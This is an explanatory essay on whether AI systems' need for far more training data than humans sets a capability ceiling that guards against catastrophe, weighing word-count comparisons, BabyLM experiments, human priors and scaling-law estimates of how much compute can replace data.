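# Does AI's need for more data than humans protect against catastrophe?

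## What sample efficiency is and why a shortfall might reassure

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data to train their self-driving systems, even if the teenager's 16 years of accumulated physical intuition count as practice. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have usually been less sample-efficient than people, although how much less depends a good deal on what one counts.

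The shortfall matters to the debate over AI risk because many people think learning quickly is a large part of intelligence. If machines lack this ability, they may never be able to do some things, however much data their developers supply, and causing a catastrophe could be one of them. Others think the shortfall mainly makes AI more expensive to develop, and that a rich company can afford the expense.

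### Learning efficiency and acquired skill

For a given task, let *n*(*p*) be the number of examples, or hours of practice, that a learner needs to reach performance level *p*. The learner with the smaller *n*(*p*) is more sample-efficient at that task and level. This definition doesn't specify what counts as one example or when the counting starts, and both choices can change the answer enormously. It therefore helps to have a separate term, marginal sample efficiency, for how little new data an already trained learner needs to acquire one further skill. An experienced programmer who picks up a new language from a single book has high marginal sample efficiency, however many years of schooling came before.

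The term "sample efficiency" may cover several abilities. Steve Newman's newsletter essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) lists learning to drive, working out the rule of a visual puzzle from a couple of examples, learning a new job and spotting the trick in a hard math problem, and asks whether these are all the same skill. If they are not, a machine could match people at one and be far worse at another.

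Sample efficiency differs from compute efficiency, which measures how much computation a learner uses. A system that goes over the same data several times may need less data but more computation. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of machine reasoning, distinguishes the two in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses "cost efficiency" for the computing resources a system used and "action efficiency" for the amount of experience with the game it required. An earlier post, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, describes action efficiency as the rate at which a player converts information from the environment into a working strategy, and credits the idea to the AI researcher François Chollet.

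In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) focuses on generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from those a system has met before. Generalisation comes in degrees. A program that learns from thousands of labelled photographs of cats to recognise cats in new photographs generalises locally. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly. People go further and cope with tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before.

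A learner that generalises widely tends to need fewer examples, because each one teaches it about many situations. But a system can also need few examples without generalising widely. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on chess knowledge that its engineers had built in, so it had little need to learn from examples, but it could only play chess. Chollet also describes the opposite case, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one on record and returns the action stored beside it. With enough recorded situations, such a table could "solve" any video game without generalising any better than it did at the start, so on this view more data can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent.

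A system that needs far more practice than a person can still reach superhuman skill. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that started from the rules of chess and random play. AlphaZero played against itself, using a neural network to guide its search for moves. After each game, the network was adjusted to better predict the moves the search had favoured and the final result. Training took nine hours and 44 million games, about two hundred times the 219,000 that a person would finish by playing ten games a day for sixty years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also searched more selectively, examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

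Other systems that learned from huge amounts of practice have been more fragile. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. As Chollet points out, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release, and it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. A system that gets its skill from heavy practice is strong in the situations it practiced most, and adaptable opponents will look for the ones it practiced least. Much of the disagreement about risk is about whether the dangerous tasks are more like AlphaZero's chess or more like Five's Dota.

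### How language models learn

Most of the current argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. These models learn in several ways, and a claim about their sample efficiency usually applies to only one of those ways.

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Claims that a model has read up to a million times more words than any person will ever hear are about pretraining. We can infer little from them about how much data the finished model needs to learn one more thing.

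Developers then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. The model makes many complete attempts (rollouts) at a task. A checker marks them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. Patel says one common method uses hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. The model must also succeed occasionally from the start, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. This is one reason AI companies pay experts in many fields to write worked examples. Newman adds that each attempt yields roughly one bit of information, success or failure, however long it lasted. Learning this way is tolerable when a task takes minutes but painfully slow when it takes a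 month. These complaints are about marginal sample efficiency, because they concern a model that has already been pretrained and still needs a lot of practice to learn the next skill.

Models look much more sample-efficient at in-context learning, where they adapt to material in their current input while their weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Samuel Knoche disputes much of the usual comparison with people in his essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026). He observes that a leading model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use a new programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once. In 2025, Newman doubted that models really learned new ideas this way. If they did, he reasoned, they ought to do well on ARC's puzzles, and perhaps the examples only helped them recall something from training. Later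 results have weakened that objection. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution on ARC-AGI-3, although the comparison covers only the levels that Astra completed.

Continual learning is lasting learning from experience after a model is put into use. People do it all the time. Newman complained that GPT-5's weights were frozen on release, so it was always like an employee in the first hour of a new job. Models have improved somewhat at this too, at least over short stretches. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Benjamin Ou of the research group Epoch AI reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. But a model that learns from ten playthroughs might still fail to accumulate lessons over months of work.

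It is fairly certain that AI learns less efficiently than people during pretraining and RL, but much less certain that a trained model does so when it learns from new material in its context.

### The reassurance argument

Getting from slow learning to safety takes several steps. In what follows, a catastrophe is mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether AI brings it about on its own or people bring it about by using AI. A capability ceiling is a level of ability that a kind of system cannot pass however much data, computing power or time it is given in practice. The reassurance argument then runs:

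1. AI systems learn much less efficiently than people.
2. Nothing else about these systems makes up for this, so the shortfall sets a capability ceiling.
3. Catastrophe requires abilities above that ceiling.
4. The shortfall will last as long as it matters.

If all four hold, AI's low sample efficiency makes catastrophe unlikely. If any of them fails, this argument fails too, but that wouldn't show that catastrophe is likely.

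Few authors state all four premises. The list is a reconstruction from writers who defend parts of it. They are usually arguing about a different question, whether AI companies are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can learn and do whatever people can.

Yarrow Bouchard comes closest. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, holds that a system is generally intelligent only if it can learn new things quickly from a few examples, however many skills it has acquired slowly. Bouchard assumes premise 1 and argues at length for premise 2. Bouchard says that the data needed to learn many skills do not exist. For example, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, because of privacy, and high-stakes negotiations happen in private. Bouchard adds that even a complete set of recordings would not be enough, because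 nearly every occupation keeps changing and a system that needs thousands of times more experience than a person will always be behind. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

The computer scientist Peter Mawhorter reaches a similar view with a shorter argument. In *AI Learning Efficiency*, he calculates that a four-year-old has heard at most about 105 million words, and he argues that a system that is bad at learning lacks something that is part of general intelligence almost by definition. He is criticising the marketing of AI, and the page does not discuss catastrophe. His definitional point is also too weak to establish premise 2. Someone who refuses to call AlphaZero intelligent can still lose to it every time, so a limit on what counts as general intelligence is not necessarily a limit on what a system can do. Reed (2026) offers a more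 practical defence of premise 2 in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that AI companies lack practice data for most tasks, though he does not think superintelligence is impossible.

Premise 3 gets the least attention, though it needs its own argument. Writers who doubt that AGI is near often leave readers to infer that the danger is also remote. That follows only if no AI short of AGI could do catastrophic harm, even when used by people.

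The main support for premise 4 is that nobody knows how to close the gap. Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six separate problems, including data efficiency, generalisation and continual learning, so solving one would leave the others. But not knowing the solution is weak evidence about when it will be found. Bouchard grants that the missing knowledge might arrive soon or might take more than a century, and sees no particular reason to expect it soon. This uncertainty is a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts of AGI, but it is less reassuring about safety, because an unpredictable breakthrough is part of the worry.

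Premise 1 has led some people to complacency and others to alarm. Knoche contrasts Bouchard with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also believes that current algorithms lack something fundamental. Byrnes suspects that better algorithms exist, and that a human-level system might eventually need no more hardware than one gaming graphics card, even for training. In a comment on Knoche's essay, Byrnes explained that this guess rests mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain performs, and less on sample efficiency.

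Critics of the argument make two main replies. The first is that machines can make up for low sample efficiency by drawing on far more data and computing power than any person, working faster and in parallel, and copying whatever they learn. The second is that a later gain in sample efficiency would compound those advantages, so today's weakness may lead people to underestimate how capable such systems could become.

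Few writers have stressed AI's sample inefficiency more than Patel, yet he does not treat it as a safeguard. He expects it to matter for work that keeps presenting unfamiliar problems, and he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. But he writes that while a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, an AI company can pay for that education once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. He also finds the prospect of systems that combine human-like learning with the advantages of digital minds much scarier than what exists now.

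## How far AI falls short of human learning, and how to measure it fairly

The reassurance argument assumes that AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. The most striking figure in its support is Patel's estimate, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that leading models take in close to a million times as many words as a person does while growing up. The arithmetic is simple and mostly correct, but it is harder to say what the ratio measures.

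### Counting words and games

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over the roughly 100,000 waking hours between birth and adulthood, that is about 200 million words. He compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train a leading language model.

Other sources support the human half of the estimate. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses 30,000 words a day, a figure from work by Hart and Risley in the 1990s, which gives 197 million words over 18 years. Estimates for small children vary more. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three published ranges for the first five years, which together span 6 million to 60 million words. Patel's rate would give about 55 million, near the top, so he is probably not overstating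 how efficiently children learn.

The figure for AI is less certain, because many companies don't publish the size of their training data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports that it pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger model, which is about 165,000 times Patel's figure for humans. A reasonable range for the ratio is therefore from about a hundred thousand (at 20 trillion tokens) to about a million (at 200 trillion). Counting words instead of tokens would lower these ratios a little, but not enough to matter.

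Researchers who study language learning often give smaller ratios. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more data than children. The ratios differ partly because training sets have grown. A company that doubles its training data doubles the ratio, even if its learning algorithm has improved. The ratio measures how much text developers chose to use, which may be far more than a model needs for any particular skill.

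Comparing word counts also ignores that the learners end up with different abilities. A model that has read 33 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry, which no 18-year-old can do, but the 18-year-old can do some things that the model can't. A fair test would hold either performance or data constant, and comparing word counts does neither.

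Games seem to avoid this problem, because a player's rank measures people and AI on the same scale. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system, reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first imitated about 18 years' worth of human games and then played against versions of itself for an estimated 13,300 years of game time. That estimate is based on DeepMind's account of the training, in which 12 learners ran for 44 days. Each took in about 25,000 new steps of play a second, and each step covered a little over a third of a second of game time. A person can become competitive in well under a year. But AlphaStar's network started with random weights, whereas a person new to StarCraft already knows what a soldier is and that walls block movement. Much of the dispute about premise 1 is over how to allow for such a head start.

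### Evolution as pretraining

Some people argue that it is unfair to count a human's training data only from birth, because evolution had already done the equivalent of pretraining. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument to Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026). He accepts that the difference in sample efficiency is real and calls it a puzzle. But he points out that language models start as random numbers, while a baby's brain already has regions wired to particular inputs and outputs. He suggests thinking of pretraining as something between human evolution and human learning.

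Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold what pretraining produces. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The 3 gigabytes is an overestimate. The genome takes up only about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to store. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they would take up about two thousand times as much space as the genome.

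So evolution can't have passed down a trained network the way a developer copies a model. It could still have passed down substantial help, because a short instruction can save a lot of data. For example, a few lines of code can make an image-recognition network apply the same detector at every position in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each corner. Patel thinks evolution probably set the brain's hyperparameters (the settings that govern how a network learns) and its loss functions (the measures of error that learning reduces). The detailed wiring would then come from experience.

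If this is right, evolution explains why people learn efficiently, but the difference remains. A developer whose algorithm lacks those inherited settings still has to find the extra data. The evolution objection is strongest against the claim that human learning must involve some trick no artificial system could share, but premise 1 doesn't require that claim.

### What the senses add

A child also learns from seeing, hearing and touching things, which a count of words leaves out. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, estimated the visual part in a 2024 lecture. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in the first four years, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up about 20 terabytes. On these figures, a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as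 a language model trained on that corpus.

A correction posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 makes the child's lead much smaller. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of what LeCun assumed. The correction also accounts for both eyes seeing mostly the same scene, and uses a more recent corpus of 40 trillion tokens. On these figures, a child would have received about 300 terabytes through the eyes by the age of 12, roughly 15 times the information in the text. Under LeCun's assumptions, it would be about 170 times at the same age.

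Even the corrected figure implies that the child has had more data than the model. Patel counts in tokens and gets the opposite result. He thinks that including the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and a model trained on 33 trillion would still have had between about a hundred and a few thousand times more. The two methods disagree largely because vision is repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives many millions of bits and learns almost nothing from most of them, and there is no agreed way to adjust for this repetition.

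Patel's better argument is that people who lack a major sense don't lack general intelligence. Someone born blind misses most of the data in LeCun's calculation and may have trouble with tasks that depend on sight, but reasons as well as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, although he gives no count. The example of blind people is good evidence that human intelligence doesn't come from the volume of visual data. Neither example shows that intelligence can develop without sensory experience, because blind and deaf people still handle objects, move around and see or feel the results of what they do.

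Experiments with models haven't settled the matter either. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small language models on transcripts of what individual children heard at home, taken from video filmed from the children's point of view. Models trained on more of this speech were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, averaged about 55 percent when trained on a single family and 67 percent when trained on all 20. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it stayed at 50 percent, which is chance. One explanation is that the models, unlike the children, couldn't see what the adults were talking about. But the 20 families supplied only 2.8 million tokens in total, far less than one child hears in three years, so the models may have had too little data.

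Adding pictures hasn't helped much so far. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train language models on amounts of text that a child might encounter, ran a track in which models could also learn from captioned images. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry in that track ever beat the organisers' baseline models. This is only weak evidence against the importance of the senses, because few teams entered and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for physical experience, such as dropping a cup and watching it break.

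### What people already know

The most direct evidence that prior knowledge matters comes from an experiment that made some of it harder to use. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game where players must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told players only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys. They then made versions with the same structure and shortest route but hid some of the cues that people rely on. A separate group of 120 people recruited online played each version.

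| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Objects with misleading appearances, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 |
| Textures as above, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 |
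| Plain-block objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All of the visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Hiding which things were objects hurt players' performance more than hiding what the objects were. In the hardest version, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original, and they moved almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25.

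People are therefore fast partly because they recognise most of a new game before they start playing. But familiar cues don't explain the whole gap. Dubey and colleagues also tested a smaller game on people and an RL agent that received a bonus for exploring. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish it, and about 6,500 when new textures hid the familiar cues. The agent needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the cues therefore cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300 times to roughly 600 times. The remaining advantage may also come from knowledge that an experimenter can't easily remove, such as knowing that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left.

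This objection is strongest for systems like AlphaStar that start with no background knowledge. It is weaker for a pretrained language model, which has read about keys, doors and ladders many thousands of times. If such a model still needs far more practice than a person, a lack of background knowledge can't be the only reason.

### Giving people and models the same data

BabyLM comes closer to a fair comparison because it limits the amount of training text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The tests include BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. "The dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" would be such a pair. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

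*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from the competition and from related studies. The highest BLiMP score was 81 percent for a model trained on 10 million words and 86 percent for one trained on 100 million. The human baseline is close to 90 percent. It comes from 20 adults who each judged a small sample of the pairs, and pooling their answers raised the score to 96 percent. Children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. The model trained on 100 million words had about twice that much text and still scored somewhat below the human baseline.

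Models fell much further short on constructions that children rarely hear but learn anyway. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent on a test of these, where guessing would give 50. It did barely better than chance at forming questions, and increasing the training data to 50 million words made no difference. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high performance still takes "inhuman amounts of data".

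The comparison favours the models more than it appears to, because most of them trained on the same text several times. The organisers of the first competitions set no limit on repetition, arguing that people can also return to things they remember. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers never justified this analogy, and a child does hear each sentence only once. Since 2025 the rules have limited models to about ten passes through the text, which still allows up to a billion words of exposure in the larger track.

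Even so, the BLiMP results show how misleading the raw word count can be. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, which learned from trillions of tokens. Most of a large model's data, then, is unnecessary for learning common grammar, though it helps with other abilities. The small models still fell short of both the Llama model and people on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another.

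There is little sign so far that children need less data than AI because their data is better, though adults do talk to them in simple sentences about what is in front of them. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another study, however, a mixture closer to what children hear did help. Teams in the BabyLM competition have tried many times to train models on simple text before harder text, without consistent gains.

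A more promising explanation is that children get better at learning as they go. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In its model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ, after allowing for how hard the word is and how quickly that child learns in general. If κ is 1, each hour of speech helps as much as the one before. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At the lower figure, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

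Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech from recordings of children's conversations, roughly what a three-year-old has heard in total. For these models, κ clustered around 1, so their learning didn't accelerate. The models had the same kind of words to build on as the children did, but this prior knowledge didn't make them learn faster. Frank suggests that children use the words and grammar they know to work out new ones, and that their memory and processing speed improve as they grow. The study can't separate these causes. It also relies on parents' reports of what children say, and nobody knows whether a much larger model, trained in a modern way, would behave like GPT-2.

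### Learning one more skill

Patel's strongest argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is that pretrained models don't learn new skills as quickly as educated adults do. They should if, as the critics say, pretraining is just catching up with evolution and childhood. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but Patel says AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have. These experts write sample answers, draw up marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic securities filings, and the industry takes in billions of dollars a year.

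Patel raised a similar point with Amodei, asking why companies build special training environments to teach models to use Slack if the models can already learn on the fly from what is in front of them. Amodei answered that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill, and he drew a comparison with early language models. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow range of text, didn't generalise well to other kinds, and GPT-2 generalised well only because it learned from a broad sample of the internet. He expects that RL on many tasks will likewise eventually make it unnecessary to train on each one.

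Spending on data is also an imperfect guide to how much data a model needs. A company that sells a model to millions of customers wants it to handle every odd document they upload, and will keep paying for examples long after the model has reached the level of a competent new employee. Patel cites no experiment that counts how many examples a pretrained model needs to match a person with a week's training. His evidence makes a large gap in marginal sample efficiency likely, but doesn't show whether the gap is tenfold or a thousandfold.

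Some critics object instead to how sample efficiency is measured. Researchers usually measure progress in pretraining by the loss, the average error in a model's predictions of the next token. People are bad at this task, and language models were already better at it by 2022. If the target is a low enough loss, a person could never reach it by any amount of reading, and machines would count as infinitely more sample-efficient. This is a good reason not to treat loss as a measure of intelligence, but it does little to weaken Patel's point about new skills, because people are good at tasks such as polishing Word files.

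A few recent studies have given people and trained models the same experience of the same task, with mixed results. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models tested beat people at the Iowa Gambling Task, where players learn from wins and losses which decks of cards to choose, and the models also adjusted faster to each result. However, the task is famous in psychology, so the models may have read about the best strategy. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 outperformed people while practising a set of alchemy-like puzzles but did significantly worse when tested on what it had learned. People's performance held up much better. Lappin reviewed recent research on reasoning and planning in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) and judged that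 models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising.

### What is left of the gap

Premise 1 is true if "data" means text. Current systems train on at least a hundred thousand times more words than a human takes in, and no plausible revision of the human word count would close that gap. If "data" means all the information that reaches the learner, the premise may be false, since a child's eyes alone may take in more than a training corpus contains. But the example of blind people suggests that most of this information contributes little to general intelligence, so counting bits is probably less useful than counting words.

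Given the same amount of text, people still do slightly better than models on everyday grammar and much better on rare constructions. Nobody has established how much data a model would need to match people on all of these tests at once, so we have no well-founded ratio to replace Patel's figure of a million.

Marginal sample efficiency depends heavily on how the model learns. When developers train a new skill into the weights, the shortfall looks large, although the evidence is mostly commercial. When a model learns from its context, it sometimes matches or beats people, as the gambling study and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest. But acquiring this ability takes a lot of data. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were too limited to learn reliably from examples in a prompt, and they cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanisms appeared only after 2.5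 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is at least twelve times as many words as a person encounters before adulthood.

The reassurance argument depends mainly on marginal sample efficiency. Developers have already pretrained the models that might be dangerous. Their further progress depends on how much new data each additional ability requires, and whether developers can supply that data or find a substitute.

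## How far computing power can replace data

Computing power is the most obvious substitute for data, because companies can keep buying more of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows about 3 percent. A developer with plenty of computation and little data can train a larger model, go over the same text many times, generate new text from the old, or have the model practise in a simulation. If these methods save enough data, premise 2 of the reassurance argument fails, because a rich company could make up for slow learning by buying more computing power.

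### Larger models

Larger models generally learn more from the same text. Researchers describe this with a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues presented a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors added by the model's limited size and its limited training data.

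The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and a leading model has perhaps 5 trillion parameters. Some people therefore suggest that a brain-sized model would learn roughly as efficiently as a person. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel replies that, under this formula, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten. He doesn't show the short calculation behind this figure.

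Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for the same computation. For such a model, making N 1 percent larger and D 1 percent smaller must leave the loss almost unchanged, since otherwise a different split would be better. The change lowers the size term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent, so

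α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears. The model then reaches the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, where

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and so

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5 times. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a plot and found that these constants were slightly wrong because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Rounding had also biased the published formula. The corrected constants give a saving of about 7 times. Both this correction and a later re-analysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), are consistent with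 the original paper's practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to its own models, trained on a different collection of text. The table shows how many times less data a larger model would need under each set of constants.

| Source of constants | α | β | Model 20 times larger | Infinitely large model | Infinitely large model, compared with one given ten times the optimal data |
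|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 29 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 29 |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 44 |

Going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion would therefore cut the data needed by a factor of only about four. Other constants wouldn't change this conclusion much. Whatever the value of β, enlarging a compute-optimal model can't cut the data needed by more than a factor of e^(1/α), which is about 19 when α is 0.34.

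The last column matters because companies often train a fairly small model, which is cheaper to run, on more data than is optimal for its size. Training on ten times the optimal data shrinks the data term by a factor of 10^β, so the size term accounts for more of the error and a larger model helps more. The saving becomes (1 + (β/α) × 10^β)^(1/β). Kim and colleagues mention models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, about a hundred times the optimal amount. For these, the formula with 100 in place of 10 gives a saving of between 140 and 330 times, depending on the constants. Much of that saving only makes up for the data wasted by training such a small model, and it is still well short of the factor of thousands between the data used by language models and by children.

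Size may explain more of the gap in driving. The network that steers a car has to fit on a computer inside the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has about three thousand times as many synapses. A network that small needs a lot of data to reach a given standard, and may never reach some standards. Part of the gap between self-driving systems and teenagers may therefore be due to the hardware rather than to how the systems learn.

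The derivation assumes that the errors from limited size and limited data add together. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that this is a poor approximation when data are scarce and computation is plentiful. They trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. The original formula implies that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one, but in their experiments it helped large models more. They proposed a different formula, which predicted the results for the largest amount of text about five times more accurately. The exact savings in the table are therefore doubtful for a model with very little data. But the new formula, like the original, gives an infinitely large model a loss that depends on its data. In their fit, this loss is 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, where U is the number of different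 training tokens in billions.

### Loss and ability

One objection is that loss is an imperfect measure of capability. Most words in a text are easy to guess, so a model could get much better at the few that require reasoning while its average error barely changed. A modest saving in data at equal loss might therefore be a large saving at equal capability, or a large saving might be a modest one.

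The experiments suggest that loss is a reasonable guide to ability in small models. Kim and colleagues chose their training methods by loss alone and ran ability tests only at the end of the project. Models with lower loss made fewer mistakes on three sets of science and common-sense questions. Xu and colleagues got less consistent results. One of their methods lowered the loss slightly, from 3.347 to 3.317, and raised the score on a test of yes-or-no questions from 45 percent to 55 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent on that test. The other accuracy scores changed by about two points or less.

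A more serious limitation is that the formula describes a model learning to predict text from scratch. The derivation is good evidence that size alone doesn't explain how people learn language from so few words. But the reassurance argument depends mainly on marginal sample efficiency, or how few examples a pretrained model needs to learn something new, which the formula doesn't cover. A larger model might learn a new skill from far fewer examples, even if its size cut the text needed for pretraining only by a factor of four.

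### Using the same text again

Most language models are trained on most of their text only once. The simplest way to use more computation on the same text is to train on it again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 finding that repeating text for up to four passes is almost as good as training on new text, after which the benefit falls quickly. With too many passes, a model begins to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting.

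Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens, about as many as a person hears and reads before adulthood. With standard methods, the best loss they could reach was 3.75, and extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually made it worse. They then increased weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorisation by pulling a model's weights towards zero. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

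Ensembles did better still. Developers train the models in an ensemble separately and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17, and that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. To match the best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text. Running many models for every answer takes a lot of computing power. To avoid most of that computation, they had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83 percent of the improvement.

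Kim and colleagues also tested a case closer to learning one more skill, giving an already pretrained Llama model from Meta 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the ensemble. Updating the model after smaller groups of examples was enough to raise the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't get that change. Even so, the result suggests that developers had been using far more mathematical text than they needed.

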